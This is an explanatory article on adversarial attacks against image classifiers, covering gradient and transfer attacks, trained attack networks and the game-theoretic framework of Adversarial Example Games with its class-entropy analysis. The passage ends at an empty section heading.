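# Attack networks trained in a two-player game to fool a whole class of classifiers

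## Adversarial examples, what the attacker knows, and who moves first

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a change that a person would hardly notice but that makes a classifier mislabel it. The usual method takes one image and one known model and searches for the small change that does the most damage to that model on that image. An attack network is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a perturbed version in one pass, without a search. It can learn to do this in a two-player game against a classifier that trains at the same time to label the perturbed images correctly. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of that game. The paper's goal is an attack that works on every classifier in a hypothesis class (a set of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture), including classifiers the attacker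 has never seen.

### The per-input problem

A classifier is a function f that maps an input x to a label. A neural network classifier gives each possible label a probability and returns the label with the highest one. The loss ℓ measures how far these probabilities are from the correct label y. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y. The cross-entropy is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

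The perturbation budget ε caps the distance d(x, x′) between the original and the altered image, which most work in this area measures as the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Bose and colleagues allowed 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 0.03125 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image. The MNIST budget is far larger, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defended a budget of 0.25 on MNIST by arguing that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

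With these pieces the attacker's task for one image is an optimisation problem:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A solution is the image within the budget that has the highest loss for this classifier and this x. The loss is a stand-in for the attacker's goal, a wrong label, and raising it does not always produce one. With ten labels, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error, because the correct label then has a probability below one tenth and some other label must have more. A loss below ln 2 guarantees a correct answer, and between those values either can happen. Most theorems about attacks concern the loss, while experimenters count wrong labels.

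### Following the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction and the rate at which the loss changes when that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the direction and moves every pixel by the full budget at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

The argument for this single-step method starts from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Moving each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.25 and an average weight of 0.1 the output shifts by 19.6, though no pixel has moved by more than a quarter of its range. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong. For such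 a two-class linear model, the single step solves the per-input problem exactly. A deep network is only roughly linear near x, so the step is an approximation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states that the method's design favours speed over optimality.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(Gₜ)), with Gₜ = ∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ), y).

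Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to its limit. The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD could stop on a poor one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods would not do much better against a known model, though, as they acknowledge, it cannot rule out an isolated higher peak.

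PGD does much worse against an unknown model. An attack transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was prepared on. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) measured transfer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using attacks prepared on a network called Inception v3. An iterated attack fooled Inception v3 on every image but fooled its successor, Inception v4, on only 22.8%. The cruder one-step attack fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Dong, Liao and colleagues attribute the iterated attack's weaker transfer to overfitting, in which repeated greedy steps exploit quirks of the model the attack was prepared on.

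Bose and colleagues later compared their attack network with four remedies. All four keep the sign step and the projection and change only G, the quantity whose sign the attacker takes.

The momentum attack replaces the current gradient with a running total of gradients, G. At each step it multiplies G by a decay factor μ and adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, so that one unusual gradient cannot change the attack's direction much. In the experiment just described, this raised success on Inception v4 to 48.8% without lowering it on Inception v3.

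Input diversity computes the gradient on a distorted copy of the image. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested a version in which each step has a 50% chance of first resizing the image at random and padding it with a border of zeros. The perturbation then has to work under many small changes of size and position.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to find a perturbation that works on an image and on copies of it shifted by a few pixels. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, this would require 441 gradients per step. But a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to an image and to a slightly shifted copy, so the attack computes one gradient and blurs it with a fixed kernel before taking the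 sign.

The skip-gradient method requires a surrogate with skip connections, the shortcuts in a residual network that add each block's input to the function the block computes from it. Backpropagation through a block multiplies the gradient by 1 + D, where the 1 comes from the shortcut and D from the computed part. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) changes this factor to 1 + γD, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the path through the computed parts of three successive blocks has one eighth of its usual weight.

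These attacks are closely related, since each reduces to the plain iterated attack at one setting (μ = 0, a distortion probability of 0, no blur, or γ = 1). Attackers can also combine them, as Xie and colleagues did with momentum and input diversity. These methods are still in use. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) builds on the same sign and momentum steps, and *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) returns to the skip-gradient method.

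### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient for each of these steps requires the model's parameters. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the target, including its parameters, and can run PGD on it directly.

An attacker with only query access can send inputs to the target and read its answers, which may be a probability for each label or just the label. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the scores change, or use the answers to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and compute gradients on that. Both methods usually take a great many queries, and a large number of unusual queries may expose the attack, as Wu and colleagues point out.

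In the no-box setting there are no queries either. The attacker knows roughly what kind of model the target is, has data similar to its training data, and has to get the perturbation right without trying it out. Here a surrogate is normally all there is to work with: the attacker trains or downloads one, runs an attack on it, and relies on transfer. (Bose and colleagues define the setting formally as part of their game.)

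*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, divides these settings more finely. Some kinds of knowledge include others, since an attacker with the parameters can compute the scores, and one with the scores can read off the label. Knowing the exact architecture is also more informative than having a list of candidates. Knowledge of the data is separate. The attacker may have the target's own training set, other samples from the same source, or unrelated data, and may or may not know how the target was trained. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published results and found that information about the model has a disproportionate effect on success, but that attackers without it can make up most of the difference with information about the training data or process.

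So "no-box" covers attackers with quite unequal access to data. Bose and colleagues note that earlier transfer studies usually prepared their attacks on a surrogate trained on the same dataset as the target, which helps the attacker considerably. A success rate from such a study is weak evidence of how well an attacker with only similar pictures would do.

### Who moves first

A full-access attacker sees the classifier before choosing a perturbation, whereas a no-box attacker must choose one before knowing which classifier will receive it. Game theory has exact terms for the advantage of choosing second.

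Suppose an attacker can perturb images within the budget in two ways, by disturbing either texture or colour. The defender has two classifiers, one relying mostly on texture and the other mostly on colour. The table gives made-up error rates in per cent.

| | Texture classifier | Colour classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Disturb texture | 90 | 10 |
| Disturb colour | 30 | 70 |

The attacker wants a high number and the defender a low one. Whatever one side gains the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

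When the attacker commits first, the defender can answer a texture disturbance with the colour classifier, for an error rate of 10, or a colour disturbance with the texture classifier, for an error rate of 30. The best the attacker can secure is therefore 30. This value is the maximin, the maximum over the attacker's choices of the minimum error rate that the defender can then force. When the defender commits first, the attacker can force an error rate of 90 against the texture classifier or 70 against the colour classifier, so the defender chooses the colour classifier and the error rate is 70, the minimax. In this example, either side does 40 points better by moving second.

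The maximin can never exceed the minimax, whatever the numbers. Take the row that the attacker picks when committing first and the column that the defender picks when committing first, and look at the cell where they cross. Its entry is at least the smallest in its row, which is the maximin. It is also at most the largest in its column, which is the minimax. In symbols, with V(a, c) for the entry when attack a meets classifier c:

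maxₐ min꜀ V(a, c) ≤ min꜀ maxₐ V(a, c).

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. No cell of this table is an equilibrium. In the 90 cell, the defender would switch to the colour classifier, and in the 10 cell, the attacker would switch to colour. In the 70 cell, the defender would switch back, and in the 30 cell, the attacker would switch back.

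The players can also use mixed strategies, which are choices made at random with fixed probabilities, and they then care about the average result. Suppose the attacker disturbs texture one time in three and colour two times in three, and the defender knows these odds but not the outcome of any draw. The texture classifier then gets ⅓ × 90 + ⅔ × 30 = 50 per cent of images wrong, and the colour classifier gets ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 70 = 50. This guarantees the attacker an average error rate of 50 per cent, whereas the best fixed choice guaranteed only 30. If the defender uses each classifier half the time, both perturbations also produce an error rate of 50 per cent. Maximin and minimax are now equal, so the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium and it no longer matters who commits first.

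But both sides need to be able to randomise for the gap to close. If only the attacker can, a defender who commits first to a single classifier still faces 70, and the gap only narrows to 20. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices if both sides can randomise. The result needs further conditions when there are infinitely many choices, as there are with images and neural networks.

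In adversarial training, the best-known defence, the classifier moves first. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a minimax problem in which the defender looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss after an attacker has solved the per-input problem against them on every image. In practice, this means running PGD on each batch of training images and training the classifier on the results. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 46% against the strongest attacks they tried with full access to it, and more than 64% against transferred attacks. *Adversarial Example Games* has the attacker move first instead, because someone attacking an unseen classifier has to commit to an attack without knowing the classifier's parameters.

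### Game models before deep learning

Treating classification as a game is older than adversarial images and comes largely from work on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled a spam filter and a sender who alters messages to get past it, and derived a filter that is optimal given the sender's own optimal strategy. This filter greatly outperformed an ordinarily trained one in experiments, but the model assumed that the sender knows the filter perfectly, which is rarely true. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the learner commits to a model first and the sender responds after seeing it. This assumption is also pessimistic, since email providers do not publish their filters in full. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) then studied a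 version where both sides move at once and one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. These papers all used the game to build a better filter, whereas Bose and colleagues use theirs to build the attack.

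## A network that attacks instead of a search for each input

The gradient attacks described so far solve the per-input problem anew for every image, and nothing that a search finds on one image helps with the next. An attack network g, with weights θ, replaces the search with a function. Training chooses the weights to make the average loss over n labelled images as high as possible:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(g_θ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over θ, subject to d(xᵢ, g_θ(xᵢ)) ≤ ε for every i.

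In the simplest case, f is one fixed classifier. Each training step passes a batch of images through g, passes the perturbed images through f, and computes the loss. Backpropagation through f then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed pixels. PGD would use that gradient to change the pixels directly. Training continues backpropagation through g and updates its weights θ, so each update can also improve the attack on later images.

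### The cost of searching and the cost of training

An attacker who takes 100 gradient steps on each of 10,000 images needs a million forward passes and a million backward passes through the classifier. For the same images, a trained attack network needs 10,000 forward passes through itself and none through the classifier.

The attacker must first train the network. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained attack networks on ImageNet for 6,400 steps of 20 images, which sends 128,000 perturbed images forward through the classifier and gradients back. A 100-step search would use the same number of passes on 1,280 images. (This leaves out the passes through the attack network itself and one extra forward pass per clean image.) But each of their networks could produce only one chosen wrong label. An attacker who wanted to choose freely among ImageNet's 1,000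 labels would need 1,000 such networks, whereas a search can target any label.

In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) found that their trained network, AdvGAN, produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. AdvGAN needs the classifier's parameters only during training, so an attacker who later loses access to them can still perturb new images.

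Speed alone is a weak reason for a no-box attacker to train a network, since an attacker with a surrogate can search on it for as long as they like. Speed matters more if the classifier keeps changing. Each change puts the old search results out of date, so the attacker has to search again, whereas they can update an attack network with a small adjustment to its weights.

### The price of using one network

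One network has to serve every image, and it may do worse on some of them than a separate search would. For a fixed classifier, the price is the difference between two averages:

price = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₓ′ ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) − max_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(g_θ(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where x′ ranges over the images within the budget around xᵢ, and θ over the weights that keep g within the same budget. The price is never negative. Whatever the weights, g_θ(xᵢ) is one of the images that the per-input problem allows, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum for xᵢ. If this holds for every image, it holds for the average, and it still holds for the best weights.

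A made-up example with two images shows why an attack is weaker when it must apply the same change to every image. On image A, disturbing the texture produces a loss of 3 and disturbing the colour a loss of 1. On image B, texture produces 0.5 and colour 2.5. Separate searches would choose texture for A and colour for B, for an average loss of 2.75. An attacker that must apply the same change to both averages 1.75 with either change, which is 1 lower. A network that can distinguish A from B and produce both changes can also average 2.75.

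Published comparisons do not measure this price cleanly. Training may fail to find the best weights, and a network that does well on its training images may do worse on new ones. Both make the network look worse than the definition implies. On the other side, a real search only approximates the per-input maximum, and experimenters count errors instead of averaging the loss. A network can therefore beat a search in practice. Mądry and colleagues had published an adversarially trained MNIST classifier as a public challenge, and Xiao and colleagues reported that its accuracy was 93.66% under PGD and 88.93% under AdvGAN. If both attacks kept to the budget, there were errors to be had on at least 4.7% of the images that PGD missed. (The lower figure is the better attack. AdvGAN still failed on nearly nine images in ten.)

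The network's disadvantage against a search is also measured on f, while an attacker who prepares on a surrogate wants to fool some other classifier. Fitting the surrogate less exactly can then be an advantage, as it was for the one-step attack on Inception v4. A search over 10,000 ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours sets about 2.7 billion numbers independently. The smallest of the ImageNet attack networks that Baluja and Fischer built has 3.4 million weights, so it must reuse the same patterns across pictures and has little room to exploit an oddity of the surrogate near any one of them. If other classifiers are sensitive to the same patterns, the attack will transfer.

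That condition is quite uncertain, because a pattern can work on thousands of images and still depend on a quirk of one classifier. The early designs provide evidence for and against it.

### Designs from 2016 to 2019

The most restricted attack of this kind uses no network. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern v that changes the label of most images it is added to. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one, skipping any whose label the current v already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that would push the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to v, and shrinks v back to the budget. It repeats the pass until v fools enough of the set.

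The patterns they computed from 10,000 training images, limited to 10 brightness steps out of 255, changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. This measure, the fooling rate, counts any change of label, even where the original label was wrong. Even 500 images, fewer than one for each ImageNet category, were enough to compute a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The following year, *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) and *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trained networks to produce such patterns. *NAG* aimed to produce a whole distribution of patterns for a given classifier, though each pattern was still the same for every image.

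Baluja and Fischer made the change depend on the image. Their training minimises a sum of two terms,

β · L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r),

where L₂ measures squared-error-style distance, r is the output they want from the classifier, and β sets how much a visible change costs. To get r, they take the classifier's output on the clean image, raise the chosen wrong label to 1.5 times the highest score, and rescale. The other labels keep their order, which discourages larger changes than the attack needs. There is no fixed budget here, only the penalty. On MNIST, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised success from between 62% and 69% to between 89% and 96%, depending on the attack network's architecture, and the digits became visibly more distorted.

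On ImageNet they tried networks that redraw the whole picture and networks that output only a perturbation to add. The perturbation networks mostly learned to ignore the picture. One of them, trained to make the classifier answer "soccer ball", added nearly the same faint piece of a soccer ball to every image, so it was in effect a universal perturbation. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) describes the same repetition in recent attack networks. In the ImageNet experiments, training could also fail outright. With the same training settings, one architecture made the classifier answer "volcano" on 88.1% of images when it redrew the picture but on only 0.2% when it output a perturbation.

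Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, returned to a fixed budget. Their network outputs a perturbation, and if it is too large, a scaling step shrinks it to size ε before adding it to the image. The same framework covers both universal perturbations, for which the network's input is a fixed random pattern, and perturbations that depend on the image. That allows a direct look at how much it helps to see the image:

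| Classifier attacked | Fooling rate, one pattern for all images | Fooling rate, pattern depends on image |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

The VGG-16 result probably means that training stopped at least three points short of the best weights. A network that sees the image can ignore it, so if the architecture can output the fixed pattern, the best image-dependent attack must do at least as well as the best universal one. The image-dependent attack did do better in another task, where the classifier labels every pixel of a street scene and the attacker wants a particular false map. Seeing the image raised success from 79.5% to 87.0% at a budget of 5 brightness steps, but only from 97.2% to 98.2% at a budget of 20.

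AdvGAN, from Xiao and colleagues, added a third network, a discriminator. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. AdvGAN's generator must fool both a fixed classifier and the discriminator, and it is penalized when its perturbation exceeds a chosen size. The discriminator seemed to improve the attack's success rate as well as the images' appearance. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the full method succeeded on 98.3% of images, against 91.1% without the discriminator. Poursaeed and colleagues had tried a similar extra loss and got worse results, so the benefit may depend on the rest of the design. When people compared 100 ImageNet-style pictures with their AdvGAN versions, they chose the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, though that test used a small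 budget of 0.01.

Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton, who later co-wrote *Adversarial Example Games*, proposed the last of these designs, a random attack, in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling* (2019). An encoder turns the image into the mean and spread of a short list of numbers, the method draws a list from that distribution, and a decoder turns the list into a perturbation. If the first attempt fails, the attacker draws again, which takes little computation. The same scheme worked on film reviews and on graphs of linked documents, where a gradient step on the input is awkward or impossible because words are discrete.

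On CIFAR-10 the attack network's success was 8% below that of per-input searches, while a version without the randomness was only 3% below. One would expect the version without randomness to do better against a single frozen classifier. The average over random draws can never beat the best draw, so randomness doesn't help on a first attempt. Randomizing helped in the texture-and-colour game because the defender there, unlike a frozen classifier, could respond.

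### New images, new weights, new architectures

All of these papers describe their attacks as generalising, but the word covers three things. An attack may work on images outside its training set. It may work on a classifier that has the same architecture as the one it trained against but different weights, because that classifier started from other random values or was trained on other data. Or it may work on a classifier with a different architecture.

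All of these designs were built to work on new images, and they do it well. The universal pattern for VGG-16 fooled that network on 78.5% of the images used to compute it and 78.3% of the validation images. The latent-variable attack has this aim most explicitly, since redrawing the latent variable gives it a second chance on a new image. But success on new images doesn't show that an attack will fool new classifiers. Baluja and Fischer tested both on MNIST, trying two attack networks on five classifiers that had the same training data. One attack network had trained against the first classifier alone, and the other against three of the classifiers together. The table gives the share of images that received the chosen wrong label, with an asterisk where the classifier took part in the attack's training.

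| Classifier | Attack trained on one | Attack trained on three |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 82.5%* | 93.6%* |
| Same architecture, new weights | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Three layers of 4×4 filters | 16.1% | 88.1%* |
| Three layers of 3×3 filters | 7.7% | 82.7%* |
| One layer of 3×3 filters | 28.9% | 64.1% |

A copy of the first classifier with new weights was no easier to fool than the other unseen targets. When the attack network had trained on three classifiers, the copy was much harder to fool than a network with a different architecture. This could be chance, since there was only one copy and a handful of alternatives, but it is a reason not to assume that classifiers with a familiar architecture are easier targets. The figures also understate the damage, because an image that received a wrong label other than the chosen one counts as a failed attack.

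None of these networks was designed to handle a classifier with new weights. Xiao and colleagues came close to testing this when they prepared attacks on ordinary classifiers and tried them on adversarially trained versions with the same architecture. On MNIST, AdvGAN's success rate fell to between 5.6% and 18.7%. It still beat both the one-step method and the slow optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons across MNIST and CIFAR-10, though often by only a few points. This is mild support for the idea that an attack network's looser fit to the surrogate can help it fool other classifiers.

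Results on new architectures are mixed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not train their universal patterns to transfer, but the patterns changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels on networks other than the one they were computed for, which led the team to call them "doubly universal". Poursaeed and colleagues trained a universal attack against VGG-16 and VGG-19 together by adding the two losses. Its fooling rate on each was three to five points lower than that of an attack trained on that network alone. On ResNet-152, which was not used in training, it reached 54.1%, a small gain over the 52.2% and 49.0% reached by the attacks trained on one network.

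Bose and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Example Games* that earlier learned attackers of this kind cannot attack entire hypothesis classes. This fairly describes what those attackers optimised, though training against several classifiers was already a step towards attacking a whole class. That training doesn't optimise the attacker to fool any classifier outside the list. The summed loss over three fixed networks can be high while a fourth network, with the same architecture but different weights, labels nearly all the attacked inputs correctly.

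### A discriminator and an opposing classifier

AdvGAN already trains two networks against each other, but its second network has a different task from the one in *Adversarial Example Games*. AdvGAN's discriminator receives an image and estimates whether it is an original or a perturbed one. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), a later variant, describes the task in the same way. In the basic version of the game in *Adversarial Example Games*, the classifier receives only perturbed images and has to give each one its correct label. It doesn't have to judge whether the image looks real, since the budget already limits the change.

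Suppose an attack network learns that a faint grey smudge in one corner makes the fixed classifier label any digit as a 3. A discriminator would penalise the smudge if it looked unlike real handwriting, so the attack network might learn to disguise it as a pen stroke, and the fixed classifier would keep misclassifying the digit throughout training. An opposing classifier would learn to ignore the smudge, and the attack network would then have to find another attack. Only the opposing classifier's training removes weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

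Another procedure from Xiao and colleagues comes closer to the two-player game. To attack a classifier whose parameters they did not have, they trained a local imitation of it. They alternated between updating the attack network against the imitation and training the imitation on the target's outputs for the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's success rate from 10.3% to 78.5% on one network and from 13.3% to 81.8% on another, compared with using an imitation trained only on clean images. As in the game, a classifier keeps training on perturbed images, but here it learns to copy the target, including its mistakes. If the target classifies a perturbed 3 as a 7, the imitation is trained to output 7, whereas the classifier in the game would be trained to output 3. The procedure also requires querying the target, so it can't be used in the no-box setting.

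Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran one round in which the classifier was retrained against the attack and then attacked again. They trained a network called VGG-F further on a mixture of clean images and images carrying one of ten universal patterns, all correctly labeled, and then computed a new pattern against the retrained network. The new pattern still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the retraining. Baluja and Fischer proposed going further by training a classifier on the output of several attack networks and replacing each network when it stops succeeding, but they left this for future work. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also suggested a min-max game between a classifier and an attack network, and cited preliminary work by Hamm.

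## The game against a whole class of classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained their classifier once and then attacked it again. Bose and colleagues replace this single round with an optimisation problem in which the classifier can be any member of a class and is always chosen in response to the attack.

### The no-box setting

Their formal definition of the no-box setting has five ingredients:

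- The target classifier, f_t, which the attacker can neither inspect nor query.
- The target examples, D, which are the labelled images the attacker wants to corrupt. The attacker has both the images and their correct labels.
- The hypothesis class, F, a set of classifiers that includes f_t.
- A reference dataset, D_ref, which resembles the target's training data. It may, for instance, be another sample from the same source.
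- A representative classifier, f_c, a member of F whose weights the attacker can train.

The attacker knows F, holds D_ref, can train f_c, and has no other information about f_t.

The game is flexible mainly because F can express anything the attacker knows about the target's architecture, training data or training method. If the attacker knows the target exactly, F contains only that classifier, and the problem is the one from the previous section. Near the other extreme, Bose and colleagues give the example of all DenseNets, which are convolutional networks where each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. This class is wider than its name suggests, because a DenseNet can represent an ordinary convolutional network.

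The results below apply to the target only if the class F contains it. A larger class is more likely to contain the target, but it also weakens what the attacker can guarantee.

### The objective

The attack network g now takes three inputs: the image x, its correct label y, and a random draw z. Write L(f, g) for the average loss of classifier f on the images that g produces:

L(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)],

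where E averages over the examples in D and over the draws of z. The attacker's problem is

v = max_g min_f L(f, g), with f in F and d(x, g(x, y, z)) ≤ ε for all x, y and z.

For any given g, the inner minimum finds the classifier in F with the lowest loss on g's images. The outer maximum then chooses the g that makes this lowest loss as high as possible. The random draw lets a single network play a mixed strategy. In the texture-and-colour game, for example, it could disturb texture on a third of the draws and colour on the rest.

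The target does not respond to the attack. Somebody trained it earlier, probably without knowing about g. The game includes the minimum because the target might be the member of F that resists g best. Bose and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows only F cannot hope to do better than this "most pessimistic situation".

This is the right problem for an attacker who wants a guarantee, but another attacker might reasonably prefer a good average. If nine in ten targets rely on texture, always disturbing texture would produce an average error rate of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 per cent, but only 10 per cent against the targets that don't rely on it. The mixed maximin strategy produces 50 per cent against either classifier, which is 32 points lower on average but avoids the 10 per cent case.

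### What the optimal attack guarantees

Let g* be an attack network that achieves the maximum. By definition, v is the lowest loss that any classifier in F has against g*, so

L(f, g*) ≥ v for every f in F.

The target is in F, so its loss is also at least v. This holds whether or not the game has an equilibrium, and regardless of how the target was trained. No attack has a better guarantee, because for any other g, some classifier in F has a loss that is at most v or arbitrarily close to v.

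The abstract of *Adversarial Example Games* contains a bolder version of this result, in which an optimal generator produces adversarial examples that "can attack any classifier" from the class. The inequality supports only an average loss of at least v over the images in D, so how strong the claim is depends entirely on the size of v.

A trained attack network will not be exactly optimal, but it still has its own guarantee, min_f L(f, g), which is at most v. The attacker cannot determine this guarantee from the loss of the representative classifier f_c. Since f_c is only one member of F, its loss is at least as high as the minimum and usually higher. If f_c finishes training with a loss of 1.5, the guarantee is at most 1.5, and it is lower if some other setting of the weights gives a lower loss. To establish a guarantee for a deep network, the attacker would have to show that no such setting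 exists.

v also has an upper limit. Nearly every class of networks contains one that ignores the image and gives each label the same probability, for instance because all the weights in its last layer are zero. With K labels, this network has a loss of ln K whatever the attacker does, so v is at most ln K, which is 0.69 for two labels and 2.30 for ten. A value of v below this limit does not by itself prove that the target will mislabel any image. With ten labels, a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.111 and each of the others 0.099 has a loss of 2.2 and makes no errors.

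### Adding clean data

A blank classifier is not a plausible target. Bose and colleagues point out that the target presumably does well on ordinary images, since there would be little point in attacking a classifier that already fails on them. They therefore add a second term to the game:

v_λ = max_g min_f [L(f, g) + λ·C(f)],

where C(f) is the average loss of f on the clean images in D_ref and λ is a weight of zero or more. With λ = 0 this is the original game. The attack network cannot affect C(f). The extra term only makes classifiers that do badly on clean images a worse choice for the minimising player.

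The guarantee follows as before. If g_λ is the optimal attack in this version, then L(f, g_λ) + λ·C(f) is at least v_λ for every f in F, and therefore

L(f, g_λ) ≥ v_λ − λ·C(f).

A made-up class with two members and two labels shows what this can achieve. One member is the blank classifier. The other is accurate but fragile, with a clean loss of 0.1, and some attack can push its loss up to 5. With λ = 0, the blank classifier limits v to 0.69. Any attack that brings the fragile classifier's loss to at least 0.69 then counts as optimal, and the attacker has no reason to look for a stronger one. With λ = 4, the blank classifier scores 0.693 + 4 × 0.693 = 3.47. An optimal attack must now bring the fragile classifier's total to at least 3.47 as well, which means a loss under attack of at least 3.07. This is above ln 2, so the fragile classifier must get some of the attacked images wrong. (It may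 not be many, because the loss on a single image has no upper limit.)

Bose and colleagues report that a non-zero λ was essential for the most effective attacks in practice. But it also makes the guarantee depend on the target's clean loss, which the attacker doesn't know. An error in the attacker's estimate of that loss shifts the guarantee by λ times the error. At λ = 4, the guarantee is 0.8 lower for a target with a clean loss of 0.3 than for one with a clean loss of 0.1.

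### Class entropy

Once g is fixed, the inner minimum depends only on the joint distribution of attacked images and labels, p_g. This suggests treating the minimum as a property of the data. The class entropy of a distribution p is

H_F(p) = min_f E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with f in F and (x, y) drawn from p,

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. The attacker's problem is then to maximise H_F(p_g) over g. In other words, the attacker looks for the dataset, within the budget, that is hardest for the class to label. With the clean-data term, the dataset becomes a mixture in which attacked images have a share of 1/(1 + λ) and clean images the rest, and v_λ is 1 + λ times the highest class entropy such a mixture can have.

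The same data can have high class entropy for one class of classifiers and none for another. Take four equally common points at the corners of a square, and give each pair of opposite corners its own label. No straight line separates the labels, and the best linear classifier, fitted by logistic regression, gives each label a probability of one half. The class entropy for linear classifiers is therefore ln 2. For a class that also includes classifiers with curved boundaries around the corners, it is 0 or arbitrarily close to 0.

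Enlarging the class never raises the class entropy. If F₂ contains everything in F₁, the minimum over F₂ considers every classifier in F₁ and perhaps some better ones. Since this holds for each attack, it also holds for the best attack, so v falls or stays the same as F grows.

The lowest value comes from the class of all functions. The best of these gives each label its true probability given the image, p(y|x), and its loss is the ordinary conditional entropy,

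−E[Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x)],

which measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who knows the image and the whole distribution. The formula in Bose and colleagues lacks the minus sign, both in their description of the attacker's objective and in the proposition about larger classes. As printed, the quantity can never be positive, and maximising it would make the labels as easy as possible to predict. This is a misprint and not a flaw in the argument, because the proof uses the cross-entropy with the correct sign.

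In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define the same quantity with the sign in place and prove the same result about larger classes. They studied what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher, which contains as much information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computation, but almost none for a reader who cannot break the cipher. Similarly, the pixels of an attacked image may still determine the label completely, even though no classifier in F can work it out reliably.

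Bose and colleagues illustrated class entropy on "two moons", a standard toy dataset of points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each label. They used logistic regression with three sets of features, each including the one before: the coordinates, polynomials of degree 3, and polynomials of degree 5. They alternated between fitting the best classifier to the current points and searching a grid to move every point to the worst position for that classifier within the point's budget.

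Against linear classifiers, the attack moved all the points of a crescent by the same amount in the same direction. Against the polynomial classifiers, it pushed the corners of the two crescents towards each other. The class entropy was lower for the larger classes, as the theory predicts. A grid search can solve the attacker's side almost exactly in two dimensions, but not for images, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests whether the method works.

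### A linear example

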